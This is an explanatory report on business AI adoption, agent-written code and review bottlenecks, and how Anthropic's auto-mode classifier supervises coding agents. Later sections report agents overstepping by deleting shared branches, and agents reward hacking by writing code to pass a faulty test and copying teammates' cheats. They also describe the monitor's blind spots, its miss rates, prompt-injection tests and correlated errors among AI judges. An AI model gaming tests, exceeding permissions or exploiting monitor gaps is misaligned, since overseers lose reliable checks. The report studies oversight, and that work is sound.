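Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to AI in the companies they studied, and little change in how work was organized. However, these were established employers, many in old industries, which would take years to reorganize even if the technology allowed it. They accept that the larger change could come from new competitors built around AI. Google helped to fund the working group, and its report came out in April 2026, before the strongest current agents were released.

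### Using AI and letting it act

Official surveys reach far more businesses, but most ask about AI in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A government paper covered by TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter. In the EU, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

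Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on what is asked and who is surveyed. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it switched to asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of any increase across that date may come from the new wording. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, cites a survey of senior executives in which 78% of US firms reported using AI, around four times the Census figure. Executives take a broad view of whether anyone in the company uses AI, and surveys that include more large firms also get higher numbers.

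These percentages don't show how many firms let AI act, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee polishes emails with a chatbot or an agent pays all the invoices. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the clearest official split. In that survey, 16% of businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, which is about 1% of all businesses. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, so the share has probably grown a good deal since. Among businesses using AI, 84% said people gave at least some input or checked the output, and only 2% said nobody did.

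Other surveys provide indirect evidence. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to extra questions in the Census Bureau's survey. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks, not to replace any. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About one business in ten responded, so the results could be skewed if firms interested in AI were more likely to answer. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported on a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized companies, which covered their use of software that helps to manage staff. The companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

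| Source | Businesses covered | Period | Share using AI | Closest measure of work handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | UK, 5 or more employees | February–May 2025 | 16% | 7% of users have agentic AI |
| Bonney and colleagues | US employers except farms | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% | 66% of users only assist tasks |
| ONS | UK, 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% | 10% of users use AI extensively |
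| The Brussels Times | EU small and medium-sized | published October 2026 | 42%, including management software | 2% of decisions fully automated |

These surveys and Anthropic's records can both be right. Most surveys count a corner shop and a bank as one business each, whereas Anthropic counts actions, so a few customers with very active agents can dominate its data. A few firms may have handed over a great deal of work while most have handed over almost none. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the share of US firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms may also not know what their staff delegate. The ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses.

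Few employers have cut jobs because of AI so far. Only 2% of firms in the US survey reported a decrease in employment. Among UK businesses that use AI to improve their operations, 6% reported a smaller workforce, 1% a larger one and 63% no change. But employment can stay the same even where agents do a lot of work, because a firm may give them tasks that nobody had time for. Some of the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied planned to use the programming hours they saved to work through a backlog of software projects.

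## What happened in software, where agents write most of the code?

Few businesses have handed much work to agents, but some software companies now leave most of their programming to them. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* described how far Claude had taken over AI development, including work on new versions of Claude.

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and other programs generated some of the remaining code, so people wrote less of the code than the 80% figure implies.

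### Eight times as much code

Each engineer merged a constant number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. That number began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Suppose the developer at the veterinary-software firm would write the reminder feature in 300 lines, and an agent writes it in 900. The clinics get the same feature, but whoever maintains the code has three times as much to read.

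Having agents write code also changes what work people attempt. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so they didn't save the company four years of salary.

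Staff estimates of the gain are lower than the increase in lines of code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a real increase in software may not be worth much to its users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, cites research that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use.

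### What engineers still do

Engineers at Anthropic now often give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers but little information. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

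People still decide which problems are worth working on and which results to trust. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment by showing models only the work that led up to a decision by a researcher working with Claude, then having them propose the next step. On 129 decisions that Anthropic picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model's proposal beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 others, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

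Engineers don't have to assign every task. In a July 2026 talk covered on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the Claude Code team described an agent that can watch a chat channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one, and alert the engineer who last worked on the affected code. An engineer gives the instruction once, and it applies for as long as the channel exists.

### Why the delay moved to review

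At most software companies, an engineer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the product. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that reviewers were skimming many changes. By June, the company was describing human review as a new bottleneck.

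It explained this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when one part does. If a part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, so the parts that haven't sped up limit the gain.

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours to deliver, with 50 spent writing the code, 30 reviewing it, and 20 on everything else, such as planning and release.

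| | Writing | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | – |
| Writing ten times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8-fold |
| Review ten times faster too | 5 | 3 | 20 | 28 | 3.6-fold |

When only writing is fast, review takes up more than half of the remaining time, and even instant writing would only double the overall speed. Speeding up review therefore helps more than any further speedup in writing. Even then, the 20 hours of other work limit the overall speedup to fivefold.

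The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but companies with coding agents also submit more changes. If developers submit twice as many as their colleagues can review, the queue grows every week. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes reading each of those 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, a full working day for more than 300 people. By then, the company thought its main bottleneck was the systems that store, build and test code, which it had designed for the pace of human programmers.

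### Agents that review agents' code

Anthropic responded by handing much of the monitoring to agents as well. In March it launched a tool that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each pull request. Anthropic says the share of its own pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the tool. The agents commented on changes, but a person still had to approve each one.

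By June an automated reviewer was reading every proposed change before it could merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. All of these bugs had escaped the checks in use at the time, so catching a third is an improvement. But the test can't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person, because it leaves out bugs that people caught and the agent might have missed. False alarms also matter, since someone has to deal with them.

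The fullest account of agent review, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), comes from a team where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Before an engineer on the team submits a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work. After submission, several agents search for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate security review follows, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

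Another program then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, such as billing. Anthropic's employees use a new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature or undo the change. Agents also do much of the follow-up. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that if a reviewer finds a problem, an agent has often fixed it by the time the author gets back.

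The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It uses reverts (changes that engineers undid) and incidents as a check, because faster review doesn't save time if people spend that time on repairs. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%.

These results are encouraging, but the total number of reverts may have gone up. If the team used to merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 50, and now merges 2,000 and reverts 60, the share reverted would have fallen by 40%, from 5% to 3%, but users would have met more faults. The revert rate also doesn't count faults that engineers fix with a new change, and it falls if agents submit lots of small, safe changes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because in November it launched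 Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests for customers, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

Agent review has its own problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. It also reports that the team acknowledges it does not yet have one control.

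According to InfoQ, the team also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. That was already true of large programs, but when people wrote the code, somebody had at least understood each part once, and colleagues knew whom to ask. Perhaps nobody has ever understood a part that an agent wrote and other agents reviewed. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Osmani, Lunt and Wang regard shared understanding as the second purpose of code review, after finding faults. More agents can find more faults, but they don't give the staff that understanding.

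Every reviewer in the process is also a version of Claude. Hadfield and Koh expected copies of one agent to make the same mistakes, and a developer who writes as paddo has some evidence of this from everyday work. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) counted 51 times in about five weeks when another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, the other model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out.

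The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs, but in only about ten changes. One large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have appeared after Claude's review. About one in four of the other models' findings were wrong. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, so a fair test would compare that with a review by another model. Still, in paddo's separate trials each model tended to fail the same way on every run, which suggests that five votes from one model are worth much less than five independent opinions.

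Anthropic still has people do some of the review. According to its *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the company wants a lawyer to judge legal risk and specialists to read security-sensitive code. It expects to reconsider this with each new model.

### Do other companies see the same thing?

Coding agents have spread well beyond the companies that make them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of the projects on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, had adopted them by February 2026. GitHub recorded about a billion code updates in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

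The best independent evidence on speed and defects comes from one unnamed company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

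Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as the developer gained experience. The company as a whole approached its target only in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers didn't raise output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

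Review changed in the same way as at Anthropic. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and within months automated review covered more of them than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Yet the rate of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, though twice as many changes at the same rate means about twice as many reverts. Some damage may take longer to appear. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a study that found an initial gain in speed but a lasting increase in code complexity, which makes later changes harder.

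Earlier studies found conflicting effects of AI on developers' speed. He et al. cite trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, but also a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. Those developers knew their projects well and used much weaker tools than today's. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most, but engineers may use AI more when they have a lot of code to write.

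Meta has the same review problem on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change by a person doubled in size in a year and that each developer submitted 51% more changes, which makes roughly three times as much code per developer to review. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta therefore built a system that approves lower-risk changes without a human reviewer. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

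These changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. These ratios partly reflect how Meta chose the changes. An AI reviewer approves a change only if it is highly confident and every part of the change is a safe kind of edit, such as deleting unused code. A separate risk score rules out the more dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate in that group would be 13.5 times the rate among the rest, even before any review. The results show that Meta can identify a large set of changes that don't need a human reader, but they aren't evidence that agents review better than people.

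According to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, the customer-service software company Intercom approves more than 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Engineers there reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its back-end code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. People may have kept the harder work for themselves, which could explain some of the difference. Intercom also points out that a person had approved every change behind its past outages. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but if people approved nearly every change at the time, nearly every outage would have followed a human approval anyway.

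A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, covered more companies in less depth. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the answers of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it, so many companies must be using agent review in addition to human review.

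The human part of that check may be weak. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Since adopting AI, 38% said review cycles had slowed and 25% said they had sped up. Thirty percent said their organization tracks how much AI it uses, but only 22% said it tracks the defects that reach users, so most companies can't tell whether agent review is working for them.

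In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a different survey, in which the main bottleneck was debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of software failures, commissioned that one. In both surveys, the biggest bottleneck was in the area where the sponsor sells a solution, so the records that He and colleagues analyzed are better evidence that the load on reviewers has grown.

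### Why software is unusually easy to delegate

Delegation is cheaper and safer in software than in most other work, mainly because a computer can do much of the checking. The veterinary-software firm can write a test that sets the clock to a clinic in another time zone and confirms that no reminder goes out at night. The test runs in seconds, and the firm can rerun it after every change at almost no cost. An agent can also run the test while working and revise its code until it passes.

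Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a case in which an agent's scientific program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising the agent noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. Tests also help less in old code that few people understand and that may have few tests. This could be one reason the gains that He and colleagues measured were concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones.

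Mistakes in software are often reversible too. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can restore yesterday's in minutes, and they can release a feature to a few users before everyone gets it. A company can therefore accept more mistakes from an agent than it could if each one were permanent. But restoring the old code doesn't always undo what the new code did. If the reminder feature texts 5,000 people at three in the morning, the company can restore the old version but can't unsend the messages.

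Finally, code is text, which is what language models read and write. An agent can read the program, its error messages and its whole history without needing vision or a physical body. Developers can also train models on the enormous amount of published code and use tests to score the models' attempts automatically.

A lawyer who drafts a contract also works in text, but can't run the contract to test it. A badly worded clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, when the other side has little reason to agree to a correction.

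## Can AI take over the supervising?

A programmer can rerun a test after every change, but some of a coding agent's actions could do damage before anyone can test them, such as deleting the only copy of a database or uploading the firm's passwords to a public website. The usual safeguard is for a person to approve each action first. In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of this job to AI by making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. A second model, called the classifier, now approves or blocks actions before they take effect, whereas the agents that review code check it after it is finished.

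### How a classifier replaced the approver

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before editing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users switched the checks off. In March 2026 Anthropic released a trial of auto mode, mainly for those users. The company warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that auto mode could still allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones, and recommended using it on isolated systems.

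The classifier mainly targets honest mistakes and overeager behavior, in which an agent goes further toward the user's goal than the user would allow. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier should also stop an agent that is following a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file.

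Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a fixed sequence of checks for each action. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, such as a ban on a particular command, but ignores any permission so broad that it would let every program run. It then allows most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Nearly everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

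The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a yes or no and errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removed these so that neither a persuasive agent nor a hostile web page could sway the verdict. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

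When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer alternative. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and its target. The user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. However, Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set it, because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check.

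After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Large business customers had to opt in at first, but auto mode is now their default too. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval, and anyone else can switch back to it.

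### 1,053 people against the classifier

To justify the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run.

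The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which is enough to calculate the full overlap.

| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

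The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If a person had also been asked to approve every action, the pair would have missed 110. Adding the classifier to a person cuts the misses much more, from 910 to 110. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, though at their average rate they should have caught about 16. Those commands were probably also harder for people to recognize.

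Six commands could still matter a great deal if one of them would have wiped a company's records. But the testers would have had to approve every action in more than a thousand sessions to catch them.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason people did poorly, because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

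The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who could lose a month of work may well read more carefully.

People working on someone else's project also lack a real user's main advantage over the classifier, which is knowing what the user meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through in ordinary use, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A user who read the agent's request would know that at once. The study therefore shows that the classifier beats inattentive approval of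 obvious dangers, but careful review by a project's owner could be much better than 13.6%. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high.

### False alarms and real sessions

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In March, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full system, which adds a second stage, blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier and its model.

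Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes matter less than they would with a human approver, because the agent usually just tries another way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

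*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which auto mode blocked 3.9% of harmless tasks at least once. The test used another company's model as the classifier, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's own version.

Anthropic looked at real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

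These sessions involved real projects, but Anthropic didn't assign users to one mode or the other at random. People may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. One Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's account chooses it whenever a session touches the company's live infrastructure. So manual sessions could contain more harm even if people were the better supervisors. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary one.

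Outside groups have tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no such safeguards, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. In October 2026 an outside review by METR found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

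### What people lose when they only approve

Anthropic's usage data suggest that careful approval was already rare before auto mode became the default. Users approved 97% of requests. About half had created standing permissions for commands, nearly all of them broad enough to let an agent run almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The approval rate is high partly because most requests are harmless, but given the testers' results, carelessness is probably also a reason. Other companies have reached a similar view, which The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...* attributes to Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon.

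In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept that people supervise agents badly, but argue for improving human checks instead of abandoning them. They argue that, besides getting tired, someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying irony in 1983. Automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases, but by taking over the routine ones it also leaves them out of practice.

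Auto mode has this problem when it hands control back. The person has to decide what to do about an action the classifier has blocked, after a long stretch in which they may not have followed the work. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The developer at the veterinary-software firm might return from lunch to a request to change the live database and have two hours of the agent's decisions to catch up on.

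Poor supervision may also make agents worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions to them. If a tired user approves any plan that reads smoothly, and a developer treats the approval as a sign of success, training will favor plans that are easy to skim. Users will then check the next plan even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed all of it.

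Their evidence for lost skill is weaker than their evidence for fatigue. They cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures whether a developer who supervises agents for a year gets worse at catching their mistakes. Still, in *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 users, most with many years of programming experience, 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code.

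One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize a step in a long plan already under way, which demands much more attention. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that an explanation can itself be wrong, can make people trust the agent too much, and doesn't help someone who has been approving actions all day.

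The proposed remedies change both the software and the job. Users could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and review finished blocks of work instead of each step. Employers could rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands, and give reviewers who miss the errors a break or retraining. These measures take time, and tracking how well reviewers perform is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

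They also recommend automatically checking anything that doesn't need human judgment and limiting what an agent may do without approval. Auto mode does some of both. They would still object that it gives people too little practice, because someone who hardly ever approves anything may be less tired but is no better prepared.

### Plans and single actions

People may supervise better when they review an agent's plans rather than its individual actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

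Users who don't approve a plan can keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so many rejections may be part of working out what the user wants rather than a sign that the user caught a mistake. Single actions are also far more numerous and mostly routine. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people actually read the plans. A plan uses ordinary language and concerns the user's own goals, whereas a request to run a command may mean little to someone who isn't following each step. Eleven of the 21 users in *Hedwig* also said they preferred to check in at key milestones.

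This suggests dividing the supervision. The owner of the veterinary-software firm would approve the plan for the reminder feature, and a classifier would check each command against what she had asked for. The weak point is that a good plan can still lead to a bad action, and an approved plan may make the user less likely to look for one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that they start supervising as early as the planning stage and rely on improvised rules of thumb. Mitchell and colleagues cite one such rule, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

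Anthropic's study tested people only on single commands. To find out whether they supervise plans better, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it.

Some companies divide the work by risk instead. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves agents running overnight but personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code.

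### Do the worker and the supervisor make the same mistakes?

An AI supervisor doesn't get tired, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent it supervises. In auto mode, for example, both are normally versions of Claude.

Some of the risk comes from how the developer sets up the check. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models judge their own work both in the conversation where they had produced it and in a new one, where it was presented as a user's submission. Models were more lenient in the original conversation, especially toward bad work. When a model rated correct and incorrect code in a new conversation, it gave the correct code the higher score 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. In one test, models became five times as likely to approve insecure code.

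Telling a model that it had written the code didn't by itself cause the bias. Starting a new conversation mostly removed it, while more reasoning did not, so developers can avoid much of this problem with little effort. Auto mode's classifier already runs separately from the agent and never receives its explanations.

A new conversation doesn't help if both models believe the same false thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. Suppose the first model accepts a fraction *p*₁ of false claims and the second a fraction *p*₂, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is then

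*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a second wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the rate rises to about 2.5%. At worst, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so the rate is 5% and the first model's approval adds nothing.

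A supervisor from a different company can find real faults, but it won't necessarily do so. In paddo's experience, other companies' models found serious bugs after Claude's review. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36, by one method of reading the verdicts). But false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and by another method it was slightly higher. The supervisor's own accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a less accurate model from another family could be a worse supervisor than an accurate one from the same family.

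Adding more AI supervisors helps less than it seems to, because their errors tend to overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard statistical formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It did no better than its best member, apart from a difference of 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. By the same measure, human judges gave the equivalent of four to six independent votes, though a test that treats the majority human answer as correct may favor people.

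A more capable supervisor can help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised their answers with and without user feedback, and a judge had to pick the version revised with feedback. When a small model wrote the answers, a much stronger judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when the small model judged its own answers. When the writer was nearly as capable as the judge, problems that were too hard for the writer were also too hard for the judge, which picked correctly only 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

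Developers can't rely on a stronger supervisor for their strongest agents, because none exists. In auto mode, the supervisor may even be weaker than the agent, since the default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 and the agent may be a more powerful Fable model. A weaker supervisor can still work, because recognizing that a command would delete a database is much easier than writing the program that uses the database. It is less likely to work when the danger is a subtle flaw that only an expert would see.

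### When agents copy each other's cheating

When agents work in teams, one agent's misconduct can change how the others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, and registered the designs and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions were to give the test inputs no special treatment, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

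Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, and an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

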